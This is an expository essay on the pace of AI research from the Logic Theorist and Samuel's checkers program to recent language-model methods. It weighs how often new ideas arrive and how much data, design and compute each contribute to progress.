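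The program added every new target to a list and could apply all four methods to each, so the search branched into a growing network of subproblems. To limit the search, the program computed a rough description of each expression, such as how many different variables it had, and tried substitution only on theorems with a matching description, which were about a tenth of those stored.

Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of Principia Mathematica in order, and let it use theorems it had already proved to prove later ones. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. According to History of Information, its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the program's inventors had expected. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive method would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems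 that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

The program's success depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It failed with only the axioms, but succeeded in 15 minutes when it also had one useful theorem. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes when the program had every earlier theorem, and 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

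### Learning to judge a checkers position

Samuel's program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it reached. It then worked back through the tree of moves, assuming that the opponent would always pick the move with the lowest score for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, with a fixed weight for the difference in pieces.

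It was hard to find good coefficients without a teacher who knew what a position was worth. Samuel used the fact that a score found by looking several moves ahead is more reliable than a score from the position itself. At each turn the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from its current one. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was 10 and the new one 25, delta was +15, and the saved score had probably been too low. Terms that had raised it should then get more weight and terms that had lowered it less.

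The program made these changes indirectly. For each term it kept a running correlation, between −1 and +1, of how often the sign of the term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. Each new observation moved the correlation 1/16 of the way towards +1 or −1 at first, and as little as 1/256 of the way once the term had a long record. The term with the highest correlation got the maximum coefficient. The other coefficients were smaller by powers of two, so a term with a third of the top correlation got an eighth of the top coefficient. A negative correlation reversed the term's sign.

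The program also selected the terms in its scoring formula, using 16 at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. After each move, the weakest term in use got a mark. A term with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it. For practice, a version called Alpha, which changed as it played, faced a version called Beta, which stayed fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. Three losses by Alpha were treated as a sign that its scoring had gone wrong, and the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero.

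In the first 28-game test of Samuel's checkers program, the version called Alpha won three of the first seven games against Beta, six of the next seven, then five, then two. Beta improved every time it inherited Alpha's scoring, so the drop at the end doesn't mean Alpha played worse. By then people were describing the program as "a better-than-average player". Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast, but "quite erratic and none too stable". He had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent scoring terms, so it could only reweigh features that a person had thought of.

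Minsky called Samuel's checkers program the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability. Progress after that was slow. Several years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the program played much better but still could not outplay masters. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a draft epilogue dated 1980, he noted that active work had stopped about ten years earlier and that two of its basic assumptions now appeared untenable.

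### Correcting a perceptron

Samuel knew of another approach to machine learning, which was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought it might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that people could build or simulate at the time were tiny compared with those of animals. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, took this approach with the perceptron.

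In a simple perceptron, detectors respond to patches of an image with 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each response by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It changes nothing after a correct answer. After an error it applies

new weight = old weight + *η* × (correct output − actual output) × detector response,

where *η* is a small fixed step. For example, let three detectors respond 1, 0 and 1, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4 and a threshold of zero. The sum is −0.2, so the output is 0. If the correct answer was 1 and the step is 0.2, the first and third weights rise to 0.4 and −0.2. The second stays the same because its detector was silent and had no part in the error. The sum is now 0.2, and the perceptron gets this image right.

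Adjusting the perceptron's weights to correct its answer for one image can make it misclassify another, but by 1962 mathematicians had proved that the corrections eventually stop if some set of weights classifies every image correctly. If some set of weights separates the two classes with every input at least a distance *γ* from the boundary, and no input vector has a length greater than *R*, the perceptron makes at most (*R*/*γ*)² errors in total.

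Often no choice of weights works. For example, a perceptron with two detectors cannot output 1 only when exactly one of them responds. To output 1 when either responds alone, each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold can't be negative, since the output must be 0 when neither responds. The sum of the two weights is therefore also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both respond. Minsky had made the general point in 1961 that such networks can weigh separate pieces of evidence but cannot use information that lies in their combination. He doubted that they would ever recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts".

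Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of the perceptron's limits in a 1969 book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a standard textbook that attributes the near-disappearance of funding for neural networks to their book. Adding a layer between the detectors and the output removes these limits, but Rosenblatt's learning rule doesn't specify how to correct the weights in that layer. Backpropagation does, but it became well known only in 1986, 29 years after the perceptron.

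### Uses outside the laboratory

Working programs were common by 1965, but hardly anyone except their builders could use them. The next table lists tasks and the year outsiders could first do each one with an AI system. It includes machine translation, which IBM and Georgetown University first demonstrated in 1954 and which is not in the table of ideas. Some years are approximate because systems often spread gradually from their builders to acquaintances and then to strangers.

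| First outside use | Task | System | Idea behind it | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Rough translation of Russian technical texts for the US Air Force | IBM's Mark II | Machine translation, 1954 | 10 |
| 1966 | Conversation in typed English | ELIZA, on MIT's shared computer | ELIZA, 1966 | 0 |
| about 1972 | Symbolic algebra and calculus | MACSYMA, over an early computer network | SAINT, 1961 | 11 |
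| about 1975 | Working out the structure of molecules | DENDRAL programs, over a network | DENDRAL, 1965 | 10 |
| about 1979 | Interpreting lung-function tests | PUFF, at a San Francisco hospital | MYCIN, 1973 | 6 |
| 1980 | Configuring computer orders | XCON, at Digital Equipment | DENDRAL, 1965 | 15 |

These uses came 3.2 years apart on average, and the longest gap was six years, so "years apart" is a fair description of uses in the early decades. The median lag between an idea and its first outside use was ten years, twice the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. The lags are less certain than the gaps because each depends on which earlier work one counts from. XCON's lag is fifteen years counted from DENDRAL but seven counted from MYCIN. Researchers were aware of the shortage of uses. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a bid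 for military research money, still listed practical applications in language, robotics and mathematics among its immediate goals.

The expert systems DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON show the difference between a clever program and a useful one. A chemist gave DENDRAL a molecule's formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. The program generated the possible structures, used chemical rules to discard unlikely ones, predicted a spectrum for each of the rest and ranked them by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one. It saved chemists tedious work that they wanted done, and a mistake did little harm because they could check the answer.

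MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards. To decide whether a certain bacterium was the cause, it found the rules that could establish that conclusion, then tried to confirm their conditions using other rules. When no rule could confirm a condition, it prompted the doctor for the information. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's proposals, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Clinics still did not adopt it. Doctors had to type for a long time at a terminal with no link to the hospital's records, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a wrong prescription. PUFF, which combined MYCIN's reasoning mechanism with rules about the lungs, was used for an easier task, drafting reports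 that a doctor then read and signed.

In 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment began using XCON, a program that John McDermott built and originally called R1. It checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and laid out how the components should fit together. The company already had the information in its computers, could see mistakes when engineers were unable to assemble a machine, and collected the savings from the program it paid for. Those savings reached an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Expert systems such as XCON were still expensive to build. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes collaborations between experts and programmers that could take years or even decades. It also describes large sets of rules that gave unexpected results because individually sensible rules interfered with one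 another.

### Forecasts and disappointments

People disagreed about the pace then as much as they do now. The most famous forecasts come from a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and published with Newell in 1958. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after the deadline. His forecasts about the theorem and the music also failed. The one about psychology came closest, because many psychologists started to describe thinking as information processing, though seldom in programs.

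The mathematician I. J. Good was optimistic about AI but pushed his forecasts back over time. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good expected machines to be able to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine to surpass every human intellect around 1994 (give or take ten years), sixteen years later than his earlier date.

Not everyone was that hopeful, and some famous predictions may never have been made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying this and that the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field is a better guide to what researchers expected. Of the respondents, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers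 within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, that in every branch of AI, quick success on simple tasks had raised hopes, and then returns had diminished as researchers turned to harder ones. He thought people solve problems with a sense of context and relevance that the programs of the day lacked. Historians still disagree about him. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but he read the original report and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

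The table of ideas shows no such slowdown. The mean gap between ideas was 1.3 years both from 1956 to 1965 and from 1965 to 1974. But Dreyfus was writing about how far each line of work had advanced towards its goal, and that progress can stall while a field keeps producing ideas at a steady rate.

Machine translation had stalled in the same way. In 1963 Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes, rated its results as mediocre and thought that first-rate translation would require computers to have some notion of meaning, which he called a "rather formidable" step. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on the subject, concluded that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect. The Air Force's machine output needed human editing to be usable. The government then cancelled all its funding for academic translation projects.

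Seven years later the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but not in the work on general-purpose robots meant to connect them, and he argued that the field as a whole had not delivered what its leaders had promised. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities multiplies with each added step or fact, so methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. The Logic Theorist spent 45 minutes on theorem 2.48, which is a small example of this problem. The British government used his report to justify ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

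McCarthy replied in a 1974 review that Lighthill's categories left out AI's actual subject, which was how to solve problems and achieve goals, whether in a brain or a machine. Researchers also already knew about the combinatorial explosion. Minsky had opened his 1961 survey with it, and put the number of move choices in a complete search at 10^40 for checkers and 10^120 for chess. McCarthy did concede that the field suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes the fact without learning anything about how intelligence works. By that test, several of the fifteen ideas are more demonstrations than discoveries, and the stricter count of eight is closer to the truth.

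The field kept growing after the reports. Muehlhauser writes that Nils Nilsson, who helped invent A* and build Shakey, later called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of expert systems kept overall funding up.

### Thirty years on the same computing power

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec instead attributed the slow progress to a lack of growth in the computing power available to each AI program. He estimated that individual programs ran on about one million instructions per second in 1960 and still did in 1990. Computers became far cheaper in those years, but laboratories bought cheaper machines and more of them, so many more researchers each had about as much power as a few had before. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, constant spending per program would have bought about 33,000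 (2^15) times as much power by 1990 as in 1960.

Faster hardware would have helped some methods more than others. Minsky had argued that no improvement in hardware could make exhaustive search practical. For example, in a game with thirty legal moves per position, each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work by thirty, so a computer 33,000 times faster can search only about three moves further in the same time. Learning methods had more to gain. Samuel ruled out neural networks in 1959 largely because the machines were too small for them, but networks with several layers also needed a training rule that did not yet exist.

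Cheaper hardware brought new uses. In a 1984 magazine article that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that the expert systems popular at the time relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computing power had become cheaper.

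## How often new ideas have arrived since 2012

Jack Morris, an AI researcher, sees the same reliance on old techniques since 2012. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), he counts four big breakthroughs on the way to today's language models. He says the mechanisms behind all four arguably existed by the 1990s, and that the data was what changed each time.

| Year | Breakthrough | New source of data | Older mechanism |
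|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep neural networks | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images | Supervised learning |
| 2017 | Transformers and the language models built on them | Text from the whole web | Supervised learning |
| 2022 | Learning from human feedback | People's judgements of which answers are good | Reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers | Reinforcement learning |

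In supervised learning, a network trains on examples paired with the right answers. For a language model, the right answer is the next word in the text. Morris traces the usual measure of error to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The version that language models use goes back to policy-gradient methods from 1992.

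The ideas on Morris's list came five, five and two years apart, an average of four years. Under the stricter standard, which counts only general methods, the ideas of 1956 to 1974 came 2.6 years apart. The longer gap on Morris's list may not mean that large ideas have become rarer, because Morris follows a single line of research, while the early list covers search, logic and programming languages. Other lines of research produced generative adversarial networks (2014), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and diffusion models (2015), which turn random noise into an image step by step. They also produced AlphaGo (2016), which used neural networks to guide a search through moves in the game of Go. Adding these three makes seven ideas, an average of two years apart. That is close to the early pace and much slower than one idea every six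 to twelve months.

One of Morris's dates is doubtful, as he partly admits. He believes that OpenAI first proposed learning from human feedback in its 2022 InstructGPT paper, but Christiano and colleagues had already trained systems on people's comparisons in 2017. Moving the date to 2017 changes the gaps to five, zero and seven years, though the mean is still four.

His claim that the mechanisms are old is true only if they are described very generally. If the idea is "supervised learning", Rosenblatt's perceptron used it in 1957, and hardly anything since then has been new. The Transformer was a specific design that did something no earlier one did, even if its parts were familiar. Morris answers that researchers might have learned from the same web text without it. He describes a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, which updates a running summary as it processes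 text, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data.

James Betker reached a similar view after almost a year of training models at OpenAI. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Betker wrote that nearly all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point if they learn from the same dataset. But he and Morris are describing where models end up, and designs can still differ enormously in how much computing they need to get there.

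### Old algorithms and new datasets

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to measure the role of data in AI advances. For six well-publicised advances, he looked at how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were when each advance occurred.

| Year | Advance | Algorithm | Its age in years | Dataset | Its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
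| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from web and news pages | 0 |
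| 2011 | Watson's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet's near-human recognition of objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015 | DeepMind's human parity in 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games in a common format | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that good algorithms often lie unused in the literature until somebody assembles the right data, and that a lack of suitable datasets might therefore be holding the field back.

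The dataset was younger than the algorithm in all six of Wissner-Gross's cases. That is a very small sample, but six fair coin tosses all land the same way only once in 32 attempts, so selection is a bigger worry than chance. He looked only at successes, so his table has no datasets that sat unused for twenty years for lack of an algorithm. The ages also depend on what he counted. He dated Watson's documents by their latest update, and people update large text collections constantly, which makes them look new. The algorithms were all "variants" of older ones, and he dated them by the older versions, ignoring whatever was new in the variant. Dating GoogLeNet by its own network design would have reduced its algorithm's age from 25 years to zero.

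All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, so their age at the time of success rises mainly because the successes come later. Computers became vastly faster over the same years, and a shortage of computing power would have delayed the algorithms' success just as a shortage of data would.

Wissner-Gross also thought the algorithms and hardware of the time might be enough for machines to pass standard human examinations, or even the Turing test, within a few years, given the right training data. By 2023, language models trained on huge amounts of text had passed many such examinations. But they were Transformers, a design that Google researchers published a year after his essay.

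### Eleven methods in three years

Morris himself says that researchers get "incrementally smarter" every month, and the argument that new ideas arrive often depends on these smaller advances. The next table lists eleven methods that drew wide attention from 2022 onwards, all for building or using language models. It gives the month of each method's first public version and an earlier work that the method built on.

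| First public | Method | What it does | Earlier work | Months since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | Gets a model to write out its working before it answers | Models trained to explain algebra solutions, 2017 | – |
| Mar 2022 | Compute-optimal training | Balances the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from | Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, 2020 | 2 |
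| May 2022 | FlashAttention | Compares words in small blocks that fit into a chip's fast memory | Step-by-step softmax calculation, 2018 | 2 |
| Nov 2022 | Speculative decoding | Lets a small model draft several words for a large one to check together | Blockwise decoding, 2018 | 6 |
| Dec 2022 | Constitutional AI | Replaces many human ratings with a model's own, based on written principles | Learning from human feedback, 2017 | 1 |
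| May 2023 | Direct preference optimisation | Learns from human preferences without a separate scoring model | Bradley and Terry's statistics of paired comparisons, 1952 | 5 |
| Aug 2023 | YaRN | Stretches a model to longer texts with little extra training | Rotary position encoding, 2021 | 3 |
| May 2024 | Multi-head latent attention | Compresses a model's stored record of earlier words | Multi-query attention, 2019 | 9 |
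| Sep 2024 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Rewards reasoning that ends in a verified result | Policy gradients, 1992 | 4 |
| Oct 2024 | Muon | Adjusts a whole grid of weights together during training | Shampoo, another training method, 2018 | 1 |
| Feb 2025 | Natively trained sparse attention | Teaches a model from the start which parts of a text to skip | Sparse Transformers, 2019 | 4 |

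Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training. A model often gets a word problem wrong when it answers in one step. If the prompt contains a few similar problems with the working shown, the model writes out its own working and gets more answers right.

Work on compute-optimal training in 2022 corrected earlier advice on how to divide computing power between a model's size and the amount of text it reads. Training a Transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment, so someone with 100 times as much computing power has to divide the increase between parameters and text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended a much larger model, with about 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of ten each, and demonstrated it with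 a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers attributed Kaplan's error partly to his use of small test models and partly to his leaving some parameters out of the count.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers produced the reasoning models. A model receives a mathematics problem or a programming task and writes a long chain of reasoning before giving a solution. A verifier grades the solution by comparing numbers or running the code, and training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first such system available to the public. Morris also mentions DeepSeek-R1, an open model with similar reasoning ability that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 made the method available to everyone but used the same idea.

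The ten gaps total 37 months, an average of 3.7, and the longest is nine months. With the extra entries from Feigenbaum and Feldman's anthology, the ideas of 1956 to 1961 came a little under seven months apart on average. By a generous standard, new ideas now arrive almost twice as often as they did in AI's busiest early years. This is a small increase for a field that has so many more people and machines. Most of the eleven ideas closely resemble earlier work, which is a median of five years older.

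A stricter standard would exclude most of these methods, because they make models cheaper to train or run, or let them handle longer texts. That would leave chain-of-thought prompting, Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which are 16 months apart on average. The fifteen ideas of 1956 to 1974 were 15 months apart on average, but the three recent ideas have only two gaps between them, which is hardly enough for a comparison.

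The table has no entry for 2026. In July of that year, the newsletter writer Jesus Rodriguez (2026) remarked in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* that almost any frontier model's release notes still described a familiar architecture, a Transformer, often combined with a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of input to only a few specialised parts of the network. Wissner-Gross dated mixture-of-experts methods to twenty years before Watson. The advances Rodriguez lists are better data, longer context, stronger reinforcement learning, synthetic tasks, tool use, memory, verification, adjustable amounts of reasoning, and the coordination of several AI agents. All of them had forerunners before 2026, and readers can rarely tell from release notes whether an improvement depends on a new principle.

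The list is probably missing ideas from after February 2025. If it were complete, the current gap would already be about 21 months, more than twice the longest in the table. Morris notes that much research happens in places "that we'll never get to learn about", and the value of some work that companies published in 2025 and 2026 may not be clear for years.

### What a better method is worth

Counting ideas treats them all as equal. Researchers who want to weigh them instead often use algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing power a better method needs to reach the same performance. Suppose training a model to a certain score takes 9 × 10^24 operations one year, and a better method reaches the same score a year later with 3 × 10^24. Efficiency has tripled. If the developer uses the full 9 × 10^24 operations with the new method, the model should perform as well as one trained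 by the old method with 27 × 10^24. Researchers call 27 × 10^24 the effective compute.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, compares the main estimates. Another estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. The halving times are calculated from these estimates and show how long it takes for the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half.

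| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time | Stated range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 7.6 months | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 4.6 months | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) | 3 or 2 months | 2x to 200x, around a forecast of 20x |
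| Epoch AI | All training, as Ho's own guess | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x to 50x |

Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after it, including reinforcement learning. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Later estimates include some of the gains from post-training. Ho and Berg put the post-training gains at roughly tenfold for the early reasoning models on certain tests.

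The higher figures also measure catch-up progress, which need not match the gains at the frontier. For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line over time through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far. A developer can catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the student does not surpass the teacher. The method of averaging also matters a great deal, since 16x and 60x are two averages of the same set of lines.

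Trend lines drawn through only a few models can also give absurd growth rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. Ho dismisses such cases as outliers, but he also doubts his own statistical model, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, whose objection Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", showed that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

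A tenfold gain in efficiency every year also seems too large for the new ideas to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs look. He considers two explanations, better data and a few changes that become more valuable as models grow.

### Data or design

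Beren Millidge argued strongly for the first explanation in an essay that readers discussed under the title *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. In 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague named Han tested it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 training operations, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7.

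Those factors amount to 1.51x a year for data and 1.24x a year for recipes. The combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far below the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. All these rates are well under Ho's 3x. Patel and Han suspect that results from small models overstate the value of clean data, because these models have so little capacity to waste. They also think that efficiency measures understate the value of design work. Many of the important design changes stopped training from breaking down as models grew, which made it possible to use more computing power.

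*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by a self-described non-expert, offers another breakdown, based on Andrej Karpathy's small language model nanochat. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The post splits this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8x from better data. These factors are guesses, meant to show that algorithms could have played only a modest role in the total. The fivefold gain from algorithms is about 26% a year.

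### Changes that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to find which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They first took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the Transformer design itself, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the inventions' benefits partly overlapped.

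That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team then trained both designs in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

A simple formula shows why this happens. Suppose that a model's error, above some minimum that no model can go below, is proportional to *C*^(−0.06) for the old design and *C*^(−0.09) for the new one, where *C* is training compute. To match an old model trained with *C* operations, the new design needs an amount proportional to *C*^(0.06/0.09), or *C*^(2/3). The efficiency gain is *C* divided by this amount, so it grows as *C*^(1/3). Every thousandfold increase in compute therefore makes the gain ten times larger, even if the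 new design stays the same. The exponents are illustrative, but the one for the new design is close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers.

The team extended its measured curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the training budget of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the later correction to compute-optimal training a factor of 3.7, and all the other inventions they considered a combined factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1x a year. Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms and found that the Transformer and compute-optimal training account for 88% of the total.

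Most of the measured gain in eleven years of algorithmic progress would therefore come from two ideas, one from 2017 and one from 2022. The rest of the apparent progress came from developers spending more on training each year, which got more out of these ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design. The series gains 63% in efficiency every year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays twofold throughout.

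The result bears on Morris's claim that web text mattered more than the Transformer. An LSTM trained with 2023 levels of compute would have performed only as well as an early Transformer trained with 1/352 as much. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold difference equals roughly four years of growth. By this estimate, language models would still have improved without the Transformer, but they would have been about four years behind in 2023 unless somebody had found another good design.

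The extrapolation is the weak point. Ho observes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and over that range a small error in the slope becomes a large one. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers at scale, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Even if the reconstruction is right, a factor of 6.5 remains between it and the 22,000. Better data or many small inventions could explain the difference.

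An idea that works well only at scale is also hard to recognise early. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject one as important as the Transformer.

### Whether a new idea shows up as a jump

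Christiano has argued that the arrival of the Transformer is hard to see at all in performance data, though a jump might be expected if a few ideas matter so much. His evidence includes language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words of text. The scores are given as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. According to Christiano, scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014, and they kept improving at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first Transformers came out. He allows that progress may have been faster after 2017, but his data go back only to about 2013, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

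The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest why there was no obvious jump. A million words is very little text, and small models gain least from the Transformer. Its advantage grew over the following years as developers built bigger models, so it would have blended into the steady improvement people expected from more computing power. A smooth trend could therefore come from one large idea that took years to have its full effect, or from many small ones.

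Averages can also hide jumps. Suppose a benchmark tests a hundred skills, and models acquire each one suddenly but at different times. The average score rises smoothly, one point at a time, while a person who needs one particular skill sees no progress until models acquire it. Perplexity is also an average, taken over every word in a text, and few people care about it for its own sake. Christiano's evidence counts against a sudden jump in general ability in 2017, but it can't rule out abrupt gains in particular abilities.

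### Research, scaling and research again

Some researchers believe that the need for new ideas has changed. Karpathy recalled in 2024 that around 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The 2020 GPT-3 paper reversed his view, because it described a system that got better at many practical tasks just by being larger. Better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", he wrote in a passage that Willison quotes, although he added that this might not last forever.

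Ilya Sutskever, who helped create both AlexNet (the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012) and GPT-3, divides the period in a similar way. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Researchers at first tinkered and looked for interesting results. They then had a recipe that reliably improved with more data, parameters and computing power, which companies preferred because research is a much riskier investment. Now that text for pre-training is running out, he thinks the field is returning to research, "just with big computers", and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

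Sutskever has a stake in this view because he runs Safe Superintelligence, which he describes as squarely in the age of research and which had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever discussed value functions with Patel. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model working on a long problem learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution. A value function would judge the work halfway through, so the model could abandon a bad approach sooner. The idea dates back to at least the 1950s, when Samuel's checkers program learned to score unfinished games. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but regards models' poor ability to generalise from what they have learned as the more fundamental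 problem.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes steady invention instead. He wrote in 2025 that the field is "constantly coming up with ideas, large and small", and measured them as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that the same result takes half the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a longer passage in which he says that every frontier company often finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10, and guesses that they combine to about 4x a year. To reach 4x, a company would need two multipliers of 2 a year, or nearly eight of 1.2. Real inventions overlap, so the true numbers would be higher.

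The post's author doubts that these gains are all separate from the growth in computing power. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and usage drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Clever engineering then brings usage back to 60%. The engineers could fairly claim a multiplier of 1.5, but anyone who also counts the new chips at their full value counts the same gain twice.

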